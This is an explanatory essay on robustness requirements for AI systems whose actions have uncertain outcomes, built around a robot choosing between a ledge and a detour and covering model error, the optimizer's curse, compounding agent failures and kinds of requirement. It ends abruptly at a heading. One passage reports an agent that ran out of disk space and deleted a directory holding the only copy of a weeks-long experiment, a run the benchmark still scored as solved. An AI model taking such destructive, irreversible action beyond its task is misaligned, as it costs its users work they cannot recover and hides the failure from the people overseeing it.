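# Robustness requirements for AI systems facing unexpected outcomes from stochastic actions

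## Actions with uncertain outcomes, and what makes an outcome unexpected

A stochastic action is an action that can lead to several outcomes, each with some probability. Most of a robot's actions are stochastic. A foot may hold or slip, and a gripper may close on a cup or knock it over. Much of what AI systems do in software is also stochastic, since a request to a web server may return the right document, an error message, a wrong value or nothing. Robustness requirements specify how well such systems must perform when an action's outcome differs from what their model of the world predicts. The underlying mathematics dates back to the operations research of the 1950s and is now used in robotics and machine learning. The same problems arise again in language-model agents, which are language models that act in steps by calling software tools and reading the results.

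An action is deterministic, rather than stochastic, if its result follows entirely from the action and the state of the world before it. *Effect Uncertainty*, a passage in Poole and Mackworth's textbook on computational agents, gives the example of deleting a file, where a program that knows the state of the file system may be able to predict the result accurately. A person calling a dog can at best have some idea from experience of what the dog will probably do.

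### The Markov decision process

The standard model of acting under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision Processes*, a section in a later edition of the same textbook, defines an MDP as a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for each state s, action a and next state s′, and a reward for each transition. For any given state and action, the transition probabilities add up to one. Work on planning often uses costs, which are negated rewards. Some states are stopping states, where no action has any further effect or cost.

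The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. If a robot's foot slips more easily when wet, the state has to include whether the foot is wet. The basic model also assumes that the system can always observe its current state exactly. Partially observable MDPs drop that assumption, which makes the calculations much harder.

A fixed list of actions is a poor plan when actions are unreliable, because after one goes wrong the agent carries out the rest from the wrong position. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates this with an agent on a four-by-three grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and at a right angle to it with probability 0.1 for each side. If moves were reliable, the sequence up, up, right, right, right would always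 take the agent to its goal. With unreliable moves, all five succeed with probability 0.8^5, or 0.32768. The agent also has a 0.00008 chance of reaching the goal by accident along the other route, so the plan works about 33% of the time.

The remedy is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, whatever has happened so far. After a wrong turn, the agent looks up the action for the square it is now on and continues from there. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) define a policy more broadly in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, allowing it to depend on the whole path so far and to choose among actions at random. They note that for many objectives the best policy needs neither the history nor randomness.

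*Decision Processes* counts about 10^60 policies for even a small problem, a ten-by-ten grid with four actions. To compare policies, a planner needs a single number for each. This is usually the expected cost, which is the sum of the costs of all possible courses of events, each multiplied by its probability. *Sequential Decision Theory*, a chapter of LaValle's book on planning algorithms, justifies this choice on the grounds that a planner can reduce the average cost over many runs even though nobody can predict how a single run will turn out.

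Costs allow the designer to weigh a rare disaster against a certain but mediocre result, which a success rate alone would not. *Planning with Uncertainty*, also by Poole and Mackworth, describes an agent whose goal is to minimise the probability of injury in a car accident. It would not get into a car, walk down a sidewalk or even go to the ground floor of a building.

### The ledge and the detour

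A robot has to get to the far side of a rock face. It can cross a ledge in four steps or take a detour. In the robot's model, which is based on past experience, each step on the ledge has a 1% chance of a slip. The total penalty for taking the ledge is 4 if the robot does not slip and 100 if it slips at any step. The penalty for the detour is always 10.

As an MDP, this has six states: the start, three footholds along the ledge, the far side, and a state for "fallen". The last two are stopping states. At the start, the robot can take the ledge or the detour. Once on the ledge, its only action is to take the next step.

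To cross safely, the robot needs four good steps in a row, which has a probability of 0.99^4, or 96.06%. The chance of a slip is therefore 3.94%.

| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Total cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | No slip | 96.06% | 4 | 3.84 |
| Ledge | A slip | 3.94% | 100 | 3.94 |
| Detour | Arrival | 100% | 10 | 10.00 |

The ledge has an expected cost of 3.84 + 3.94 = 7.78, which is less than 10, so a robot that minimises expected cost takes the ledge. Each crossing has a cost of 4, or 100 if the robot slips. Slips happen on fewer than one crossing in twenty-five but account for about half of the expected cost.

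Planning programs usually reach the same figure by working backwards, because that method still works when there are too many possible sequences of events to list. Before the last step, the robot has a 99% chance of a total of 4 and a 1% chance of a total of 100, which averages 4.96. One step earlier, it has a 99% chance of reaching that position and a 1% chance of a total of 100, which averages 5.91. Repeating the calculation for the two steps before that gives 6.85 and then 7.78.

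The choice depends on the penalties as much as on the probabilities. In the grid of *Making Complex Decisions*, a shortcut runs close to a square with a penalty of 1. When each move carries a penalty of 0.04, the best policy takes the long way round. When the penalty per move is between 0.085 and 0.4278, with the same unreliable motion, the best policy takes the shortcut and accepts the risk. When the penalty per move is close to zero, an agent next to the penalty square heads directly away from it, even if that means hitting a wall repeatedly until it happens to veer off in a safe direction.

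### Where the randomness comes from

The body or tool that carries out an action is one source. The controller orders a step forward and the leg produces a slide to the left. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a set of Atari video games with adjustable randomness, describe this as a faulty channel between the action a that the system chose and the action ã that it carried out. If C(ã | a) is the probability that the channel turns one into the other, then the overall transition probability is

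P(s′ | s, a) = Σ C(ã | a) · P(s′ | s, ã),

where the sum runs over all actions ã. A model that has learned how the world responds to actions, but has not learned C, will be wrong in a systematic way.

The surroundings add randomness unrelated to the action. In the modified version of Breakout, a ball that should destroy a block has a 0.15 probability of bouncing off without effect, wherever the player moves the paddle. In the ledge example, a gust of wind would be this kind of randomness. The surroundings can also change over time in ways that alter the probabilities themselves, either suddenly, gradually or in a recurring pattern such as the seasons.

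Other agents, such as drivers, pedestrians or a second robot, also make outcomes uncertain. An MDP can include their behaviour in its transition probabilities as long as their habits are stable, but this works less well when they watch the system and adapt to it.

Finally, chance may enter through the system itself, as with the randomised policies of Suilen and colleagues. Language models are another example. They compute a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draw one at random, so the same agent with the same task may call a different tool on a second run. Results can therefore vary even when the tools are perfectly reliable.

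### Three kinds of unexpected outcome

When a system follows a fixed plan, any state other than the one the plan predicts for each step is unexpected. Defining an unexpected outcome is harder for a policy, because several next states are consistent with the model. In *Policy Regression for Monitoring Execution in Goal Reasoning Systems*, Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila point out that earlier work on goal reasoning systems had defined expectations only for fixed sequences of actions, and they set out to extend the definition to policies. A definition that covers policies has to refer to probabilities. An outcome is unexpected if the system's model gave it a low probability, gave it a wrong probability or did not include it.

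An outcome can be unexpected because its probability is low, even if the model contains no mistake. For example, a robot crossing dry rock may slip when the true chance of a slip is 1% per step, as in its model. The robot's designers knew that this would happen on some crossings, and they could have equipped it with a response, such as a rope or a way of climbing back.

Suppose that it rained overnight, and the true chance of a slip is well above 1%. The robot still computes 7.78 and takes the ledge. When it slips, the slip looks the same as it would on dry rock, so this single event isn't enough to show that the model was wrong. This is a model error, a difference between the probabilities or outcomes that a system assumes and those of the world. Such errors are common because designers rarely know transition probabilities exactly and instead estimate them from a limited number of trials.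 Suilen and colleagues call the requirement of exact knowledge "often prohibitive in practice".

The problem remains when a system learns the probabilities from experience. Barsainyan and colleagues tested two programs, DreamerV3 and STORM, that learn a "world model" of a game, in effect an estimate of its transition probabilities. They compared the variance, or spread, of outcomes in each learned model with the true variance. In the standard setting, the learned models underestimated the variance by 1.25 and 1.32. The gaps rose to 300.34 and 325.21 after the researchers added random events outside the player's control. A model that underestimates variance gives too little probability to outcomes far from the average, which are the ones that matter for a robot on a ledge.

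In the remaining case, the outcome is missing from the model. The robot places its foot correctly, the foot holds, and the ledge breaks off the cliff. The model contains only "holds" and "slips", whose probabilities already add up to one, so it has no probability for "breaks" to correct. The policy fails too, because it assigns actions only to states in the model, and the robot is now in none of them. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives a real example from image recognition. Dietterich's group trained a system to sort pictures of stream insects into 54 groups. Nets dipped in streams also bring up leaves, twigs and other species, and the system had to place each of them in one of the 54 groups. Researchers can also create such cases on purpose. The Conversation's *Embrace the unexpected* describes a digital version of Monopoly in which a player who passes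 Go pays a wealth tax instead of collecting 200 dollars.

An outcome of any of these kinds may also go unnoticed. A slip may crack a joint that has no sensor, and a web service may return last year's price in the usual format. Because the results of these silent failures look normal, a system needs detection methods as well as planning methods.

### Randomness, ignorance and unknown unknowns

A probability such as 1% may reflect true randomness or only a lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that would remain however much the system learned. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data or better sensors could reduce. The boundary between them depends partly on what the system can observe. *Effect Uncertainty* notes that a stochastic system can be treated as a deterministic one whose results depend on an unobserved feature.

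On the ledge, every stone might give way with probability 1%, or one stone in a hundred might be loose and always give way while the other ninety-nine never do. A robot that cannot tell loose stones from firm ones will estimate 1% per step and an average cost of 7.78 in both cases. But a camera that can spot loose stones would prevent every slip in the second case and none in the first. Over repeated crossings, the robot slips now and then in the first case, whereas in the second it slips every time if a loose stone lies on its path and stays there.

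Barsainyan and colleagues give the general formula. If o is what the system observes and s the true state, then

Var[s′ | o, a] = E[Var[s′ | s, a]] + Var[E[s′ | s, a]].

The first term is the variation that would remain if the system knew the true state. The second arises because several true states look alike. If a slip counts as 1 and a safe step as 0, the total variance on the ledge is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, whether every stone carries the same risk or a few are loose and the rest are firm. All of this variance belongs to the first term when the risk is the same on every stone, and to the second when only a few stones are loose.

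Dietterich uses "known unknowns" for uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and "unknown unknowns" for aspects that its models do not capture. If a robot's model includes the chance of a slip but not the collapse of the ledge, the slip is a known unknown and the collapse is an unknown unknown. A wrong probability is harder to classify. If the model contains only a single figure of 1% for the chance of a slip, the robot cannot represent the possibility that the figure is wrong. If it contains a range of slip chances, any of which might be the true one (called an uncertainty set in robust planning), the doubt about the figure becomes a known unknown. Dietterich accordingly discusses errors in transition probabilities among the known unknowns.

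Dietterich argues that designers cannot anticipate every outcome, however much effort they make. Nobody can list all the conditions that an action needs in order to succeed, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but there must also be no potato in the tail pipe. Nor can anyone list all the consequences of an action, which is the ramification problem. A complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because the error rate of a learned model grows roughly in proportion to its complexity divided by the amount of training data. A model of everything would therefore need an enormous amount of data before its estimates were accurate enough to be useful. On this argument, a model will always omit some outcomes, and the designer can only choose which ones.

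### A borderline case: the hundredth slip

Suppose the robot has taken 10,000 steps on ledges like this one and now slips for the hundredth time. The model assigns a 1% chance of slipping to each step, so it predicts 100 slips, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). The total is therefore what the model predicts, but a slip on this particular step was still unlikely, and it brings the same penalty of 100 as the first slip.

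Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about surprise. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman observe that when a lottery is guaranteed to have a winner, it is not surprising that someone won, however long the odds against each ticket. Whether an event is unexpected therefore depends largely on how it is described. The hundredth slip is unexpected as the outcome of one step, because the model gave it a low probability, but the total number of slips is what the model predicts. The robot should have a response ready for the slip but should not change its 1% estimate. If the hundredth slip had come after three thousand steps, when the model predicts thirty slips, it would have been strong evidence that the estimate was wrong.

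Low probability by itself is a loose test, though. Baras and Na'aman point out that a reader does not expect the exact distance between their face and the page, yet is not surprised by it. Similarly, the exact spot where the robot's foot lands, to a tenth of a millimetre, has a tiny probability at every step, so by this test every step would be unexpected. Baras and Na'aman conclude that a surprising fact must be significant to the person as well as unexpected. For a robot, the choice of states plays a similar role. The designer groups together all the landing spots from which the robot can carry on in the same way with the same effort, and can then sensibly ask which outcomes are improbable. There is still no fixed threshold for a "low" probability, because it depends on how often the robot acts and how much harm a bad outcome does.

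### Attacks and wrongly stated goals

Dietterich argues that a high-stakes system must be robust to five things: mistakes by its human operators, wrongly stated goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model leaves out. Unexpected outcomes of stochastic actions fall under the last two. Attacks and wrongly stated goals can do as much damage but work differently.

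An attacker chooses the outcome and can choose again after seeing the defence, so no fixed probability describes what the attacker will do. Rain makes the ledge slippery on some days whether or not the robot means to use it, but a saboteur pours oil on the ledge on the day the robot comes, and moves to the detour if the robot does. The terminology of robust planning can obscure this difference, because Suilen and colleagues, like others in the field, describe robust planning as a game against an adversary called "nature", which picks the worst transition probabilities that the uncertainty set allows. This adversary is a device for calculating a worst case and represents the planner's ignorance, whereas a real attacker need not stay within the set.

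When a goal is stated wrongly, an AI system can cause harm even if every action has the outcome its model predicted. Dietterich's example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. Taken literally, the order could involve breaking laws and injuring pedestrians. In the rock-face example, the designer might have forgotten that the robot kicks stones onto a footpath below at each step. The robot crosses without slipping, at a cost of 4, and a walker is hurt. Even if the robot could have foreseen every one of its steps, it would still have taken the ledge, because the mistake is in the costs and not in the estimated chance of a slip.

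## Why good average performance is not enough

The policy with the lowest expected cost does best on average if its model is correct. The case for requiring more than a good average rests on four premises: no system has a complete and correct model of its actions, planners tend to choose options that their models overrate, small failure rates compound over many steps, and some outcomes are permanent, so later results cannot offset them. If these premises hold, a system with an excellent average can still fail badly in use, and its designers have to specify separately how it must perform when an action goes wrong.

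### Why models are always incomplete

The qualification problem arose when AI researchers tried to write common sense as sentences of logic. McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many conditions a designer adds, somebody will think of another. McCarthy also imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to someone who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. If the questioner rules out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter. On hearing the official solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

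McCarthy's remedy is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. A program assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. It can then make a plan, but one further fact, such as a leak, can overturn it. The robot's model of the ledge contains a similar assumption, because it lists only "holds" and "slips" as outcomes.

The ramification problem is the corresponding difficulty with effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes a suitcase with two locks. Opening one lock opens the suitcase only if the other is already open, so an action's effect can depend on things the action does not touch. The same article finds that standard logical models of action are of little help in reasoning about failure. They guarantee an action's usual effects if its conditions hold, and otherwise guarantee nothing. They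 therefore do not distinguish boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, which a person cannot even attempt, from withdrawing money from an empty account, which a person can attempt but should expect to fail.

Many of the gaps that these two problems leave in every model are harmless, but some are not. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, then added noise to the agent's model. When the noise affected only irrelevant details, such as the position of a distracting object, the agent succeeded 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. When most of the noise affected relevant facts, such as the position of the key, the agent succeeded only 37% of the time. Yet the two models' total prediction errors differed by only 1%. They also found that models trained on data were systematically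 wrong about rare events that decided the outcome, and mistakes about such events barely change the average error. A designer who knows only a model's average accuracy therefore cannot tell whether it is good enough to plan with.

### Why planners choose overrated options

Suppose that the true chance of a slip on the ledge is 2% per step and not 1%. The robot then crosses safely with probability 0.98^4, or 92.24%, and the expected cost is 0.9224 × 4 + 0.0776 × 100 = 11.45. The detour, at 10, was the better choice. For any slip chance p, the expected cost of the ledge is

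100 − 96(1 − p)^4,

which equals 10 when p is 1.6%. The best choice flips at that point, so an error of six-tenths of a percentage point is enough to make the robot's decision wrong.

The robot takes the ledge only when it estimates the chance of a slip at below 1.6%. If it underestimates that chance, it takes the ledge and the mistake leads to falls, whereas an overestimate sends it on the detour, where slips play no part. Choosing the option that looks best therefore favours errors that make a risky option look good.

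*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and a planner's estimates of them are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The planner picks that option, so it expects an average gain of 0.85 but gets nothing. The gap widens as the number of options grows. For a large number N of options with similar real values and independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, it is roughly σ√(2 log N).

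A model's errors also tend to be largest at the solution the optimiser picks. Dietterich points out that the best solution to an optimisation problem often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A setting can take any value from 0 to 1. The true result rises steadily to 100 at a setting of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a setting of 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin, and the line fits well, with a typical error of about 6 points. Because the line always rises, the optimiser picks a setting of 1, where the line predicts 99.5 but the true result is 0.

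Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting designed so that no method could improve on random assignment. A standard method, which used models both to choose assignments and to evaluate them, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. The researchers surveyed 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, and 53 evaluated their policies with a model this way.

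The effect also appears in planners that use learned world models. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, took a planner for a simulated maze that repeatedly adjusts its actions to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. They executed its plans from the same starting points after different numbers of adjustments. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 after 10 adjustments, then was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between predicted and real error grew from 8.6 to 16.7 as most of the extra computation went into finding actions that the model overrated.

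This does not happen to every planner. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) tested planners in four simulated environments. In two, most failures occurred because the planner never tried a good plan that the model would have ranked higher. In the other two, the model ranked bad plans too highly. One of these was Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks. Averaging the 30 most similar human or scripted demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of its 168 tasks, while using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. Overrating is thus a serious problem when a model's errors are large compared with the real differences between options. The ledge meets this condition because going from 1% to 2% adds 3.67 to its expected cost, while only 2.22 separates it from the detour on dry rock.

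### How small failure rates compound

If each step of a task has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, then the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of an unbroken run drops below one half at the 69th step. To complete all 100 steps nine times out of ten, a system needs to be about 99.9% reliable at each step. Yet a 99% reliable system and a 99.9% reliable system would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

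This result depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If all 100 steps depended on one shared condition that held 99% of the time, such as a working network connection, they would all succeed 99% of the time. A system may also recover from a failed step. For these reasons, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, and the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) finds that experiments have not confirmed it as a law.

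Language-model agents can do better or worse than the independence baseline. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models, one model completed 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would complete 0.758^4, or 33.0%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes this gap to an agent's tendency to persist in a mistake once it has made one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found the same tendency in 2,518 agent runs, some 200 steps long. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

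Some evidence suggests that failures become rarer as a task goes on, but it is hard to interpret. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord has since concluded that the rate falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish such a fall. If some tasks are hard and others easy, each with its own constant failure rate, the hard ones produce most of the early failures. The average rate among the remaining runs then falls, even though the rate within each task stays the same. In four experiments by Zhao, asking a model for twice as many steps made it less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer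 tasks may therefore be worse than the simple formula implies, and the 37% figure illustrates the problem rather than forecasting any particular system's performance.

### Outcomes that no later success can offset

The usual reason for using expected cost is that costs even out over many runs, which requires the runs to continue. With a 1% chance of a slip per step, the robot will more likely than not have slipped by its 69th step, early in its eighteenth crossing. Savings from other crossings can cover a repair, but if the slip destroys the robot, there are no later crossings to make up the loss. An owner with a thousand robots could still average over the fleet, but that doesn't help someone who loses their only robot or their only copy of a file.

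Rahman and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. Each step was reasonable in itself, but the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The benchmark still scored the run as solved, so it counts as a success in the agent's average success rate.

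### Would sound beliefs be enough?

Decision theorists can object that a separate demand for robustness adds nothing, because an ideal agent already maximises expected utility. It gives every possible outcome a probability and a value, and chooses the action with the best average. Such an agent would give some weight to the possibility of wet rock instead of relying on a single figure of 1%, and would take the detour once that weight was large enough. If a fall would destroy it, it would give that outcome a suitably low value. Its calculation would include compounding, just as the figure of 7.78 covers all four steps on the ledge. It could even remove the optimizer's curse with the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge and so lowers estimates that look too good. On this view, a robot that falls too often has poor beliefs or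 assigns the wrong values to outcomes.

An example in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) supports the objection. An agent can stay, which earns nothing, or switch, which earns 1 in one possible world and loses c in another. Suppose the second world has a probability of 1% and c is 200. Always switching is then the best policy with probability 99%, yet it loses 1.01 per step on average, twice as much as choosing at random. The mistake is to plan only for the most likely world, which an expected-utility maximiser would not do.

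The objection therefore defeats the premises about overrating, compounding and permanence as criticisms of an ideal agent. But it assumes the agent has sound beliefs, which an agent with an incomplete model lacks. McCarthy rejected the suggestion that probabilities would solve the qualification problem. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they usually never list these as possibilities and assign them probabilities. Likewise, the model used by the robot on the ledge doesn't include a collapse, so the robot can't count one in its average. Its designer could add an outcome called "something else", but would have no basis for deciding how likely or how bad it was, or whether it was likelier on the ledge or on the detour.

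Even when the possible models are known, averaging over all of them turns a Markov decision process (MDP) into a partially observable MDP, which is harder to solve. Real planners therefore use approximations, and these make them overrate plans again.

### Can the system learn the true probabilities?

A model error need not last. With enough crossings, the robot could tell a 1% slip rate from a 2% one, and a planner that keeps updating its estimates would eventually make the right choice. Choosing an overrated option even produces the data needed to correct its estimate. This objection largely succeeds where failures are frequent and do little harm, as with web requests that time out. It weakens the premises about incomplete models and overrated options, because wrong probabilities improve with experience.

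The robot learns slowly on the ledge, and every slip brings a penalty of 100. In 100 steps, it should expect one slip if the slip rate is 1% and two if it is 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If its initial estimate of the slip rate is too high, it takes the detour and learns nothing about the ledge. More data also does not help when the model has the wrong form, as in the straight-line example.

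Permanent outcomes are a harder obstacle. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell them apart in advance. By the time it learns which is which, it can no longer use the knowledge. Plaut notes that most learning methods with mathematical guarantees amount to trying every possible behaviour, which assumes that the system can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can learn safely if it asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and that it needs to ask less and less often. However, the proof requires that a mentor is available and that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. Agents that face permanent outcomes therefore still need protection before they have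 finished learning.

### Will more capable systems be robust anyway?

Because of compounding, a small gain in reliability per step can also make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a given level. If steps are independent, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step moves the point at which success falls below one half from 69 steps to 693. More capable systems should also have better models of the world and notice more of their own mistakes. In *Beyond pass@1*, the three models that held up best still succeeded on at least 79% of the longest tasks.

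This is a good answer to the premise about compounding if task length is fixed, but people give longer tasks to more capable systems. At 99.9% reliability per step, a task of 693 steps is about as likely to fail as a task of 69 steps at 99%. Greater capability can also mean more powerful search, and the maze experiments of Liu and colleagues show that more search on an unchanged model mostly increases the overrating. A better model will still leave something out, and greater capability doesn't make a deleted file recoverable. The evidence that capability brings robustness is also mixed. In *Beyond pass@1*, the model with the highest success rate on short tasks declined steeply on long ones.

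### The cost of caution

Caution can do harm too. A robot that takes the detour when the rock is dry wastes 2.22 per crossing, while one that takes the ledge when the slip rate is 2% wastes 1.45. A designer who thought the two slip rates equally likely should therefore send the robot along the ledge. Delay may also hurt someone, for instance if the robot is carrying medicine. And a system that always abstains never learns anything, as Plaut points out.

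Safety can sometimes be improved with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut reports an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues in which 12 language models worked on 144 simulated tasks with software tools. When the researchers added an instruction to quit in certain risky situations, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3. Another language model assigned the scores, and the experiment could not separate the effect of quitting from that of telling a model to be careful.

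This objection doesn't refute any of the four premises, but it limits what follows from them. An incomplete model is a reason to want protection against its errors, but not to accept an unlimited loss in average performance. Planners can limit excess caution, for example by guarding only against probabilities that the data make plausible. A requirement for the robot would have to state how much loss in average performance is acceptable and which failures the robot must be protected against in return.

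## What robustness means and how it is written as a requirement

A system is robust if a stated property holds, to a stated degree, under a stated range of disturbances. Calling the robot on the rock face "robust" specifies none of these, so nobody can test the claim. One engineer might take it to mean that the robot keeps its footing in the rain, and another that it reaches the far side with a broken camera. A complete claim would be that the robot crosses the ledge without falling (the property) on at least 95% of crossings (the degree) as long as the chance of a slip is at most 1.2% per step (the range). This is true because 0.988^4 is 95.3%. It becomes false if the range extends to 2%, where 92.24% of crossings succeed, or if the degree rises to 99%.

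Different fields fill in the three parts differently. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues report that the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, recorded seventeen definitions of robustness from various sciences. They interpret all seventeen as delivering correct service despite possibly adverse situations. The definitions differ in which situations count: all situations, all adverse ones, only the adverse ones that the specification names, or only those it does not name.

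Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose a similar rule in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Under their rule, a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" of conditions, and documented evidence. The definition of failure corresponds to the property, and the envelope to the range. The evidence supports the claim but isn't part of its meaning. Because evidence can go out of date, Pan and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model or tool changes.

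The property has to specify what counts as a failure. Suppose the robot detects water on the ledge and turns back. Pan and colleagues would consider this reliable behaviour, because they count it as a success when a system finds its reasoning unsupported and abstains or calls a human. A clinic waiting for medicine, however, might count every undelivered package as a failure, whatever the reason. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid.

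Designers can limit the range of outcomes a requirement covers by probability (a slip chance of up to 2%), by size (wind of up to 40 kilometres an hour) or by number (at most one failed sensor). A range defined this way leaves out outcomes that the designers failed to imagine. A requirement can cover some of these if it specifies an effect without specifying its cause. For example, a legged robot might have to stop within one second whenever a foot loses contact with the rock, whether the foot slipped or the ledge broke.

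The degree can be absolute or relative. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a relative measure for language-model agents. They run the same tasks with and without deliberately caused tool failures and define fault robustness as

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1),

where Acc_0 is the share of tasks completed under normal conditions and Acc_fault is the share completed with failures. An agent that completes 50% of its tasks in both cases scores 1. An agent that falls from 95% to 90% scores 0.95, although it is more useful in both cases. The ratio measures how much the failures cost, so a requirement that uses it also needs a minimum for Acc_fault itself.

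### Reliability, fault tolerance, resilience and safety

Lussier and colleagues define reliability as the continuous delivery of correct service for a period of time. A robot that has crossed dry ledges for a year without falling is reliable in dry weather, but if it falls in the first drizzle, it is not robust to rain. Conversely, an agent that completes half its tasks whether or not web servers time out is unreliable but robust to time-outs, in the relative sense. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat robustness as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency between repeated runs, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

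Fault tolerance concerns faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software bug. Lussier and colleagues reserve "robustness" for adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light. On their definitions, a robot can have either property without the other. For example, a robot with a spare for every motor but no means of gripping wet rock is fault-tolerant but not robust. They concede that faults and adverse situations are hard to separate in practice, especially for sensors and motors. Rain on a camera lens could count as either. The distinction often matters little to a robot choosing an action, because a slip carries the same penalty whether the rock was wet or the motor was weak. A requirement can avoid the problem by including both kinds of disturbance in the range it covers.

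Resilience concerns what happens after a failure. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a model with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. An error is an incorrect internal state, and fault tolerance returns the system from error to OK before anyone outside notices. If that does not work, failure management is meant to make the failure safe, as when a faulty train comes to a halt and the operator takes it out of service. Resilience is the return to OK from an unsafe failure, for instance when a railway revises its signalling after a crash. A company that loses a robot in a fall and has another on the ledge the next day is resilient, even if its robots fall often. If it had only one robot that almost never fell, the robot would be robust but the company would not be resilient, because one fall would end its work.

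Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A robot that stops at the first drop of rain may be safe without being robust at its job, while one that crosses a ledge in any weather but kicks stones onto walkers below is robust at crossing but unsafe. *Safety and Robustness*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, includes safety in its definition of robustness: under harsh conditions, a robust system has to preserve safety first, and its function only as far as safety permits. The paper adds that safety must cover how a system stops and the consequences of stopping, which matters for a robot that stops halfway along a ledge.

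### Five forms of requirement

Once designers have chosen a property, a range and a degree, they can write the requirement in several forms. Each restricts something different.

| Form | Example for the rock face | What it leaves unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | The expected cost of a trip is at most 10 | How the cost is spread over trips |
| Chance constraint | The chance of a fall is at most 5% per trip | How much damage a fall does |
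| Limit on the worst share of outcomes | The average cost of the worst tenth of trips is at most 50 | Costs in the other nine-tenths |
| Guarantee for every model in a set | One of the limits above holds for every slip chance from 1% to 2% | Slip chances and outcomes outside the set |
| Return to a safe state | From every state that it can enter, the robot can get back to firm ground | Whether the robot ever finishes its task |

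A limit on average loss is the weakest protection against rare disasters, because small losses on many trips can offset a very large loss on one. A chance constraint limits how often the disaster happens. A limit on the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), also accounts for the disaster's size. A guarantee that holds over a set of possible probabilities adds protection against a wrong estimate of them, and it can be combined with any of the other forms.

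Requiring a way back to safety is the strictest of the five requirements when applied to the ledge. A fallen robot cannot return to firm ground, so any chance of slipping, however small, rules out the ledge and leaves only the detour. The robot could take the ledge if it had a rope that held after every slip. Designers can relax the requirement by adding a probability, such as a 99% chance of getting back.

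Some rules combine several limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a "societal risk curve", which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. This amounts to a series of chance constraints that become stricter as the harm grows. For the robot, the curve might permit a scratched leg once a week, a fall once a year and an injured walker once in ten thousand years.

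### A 5% limit on falls

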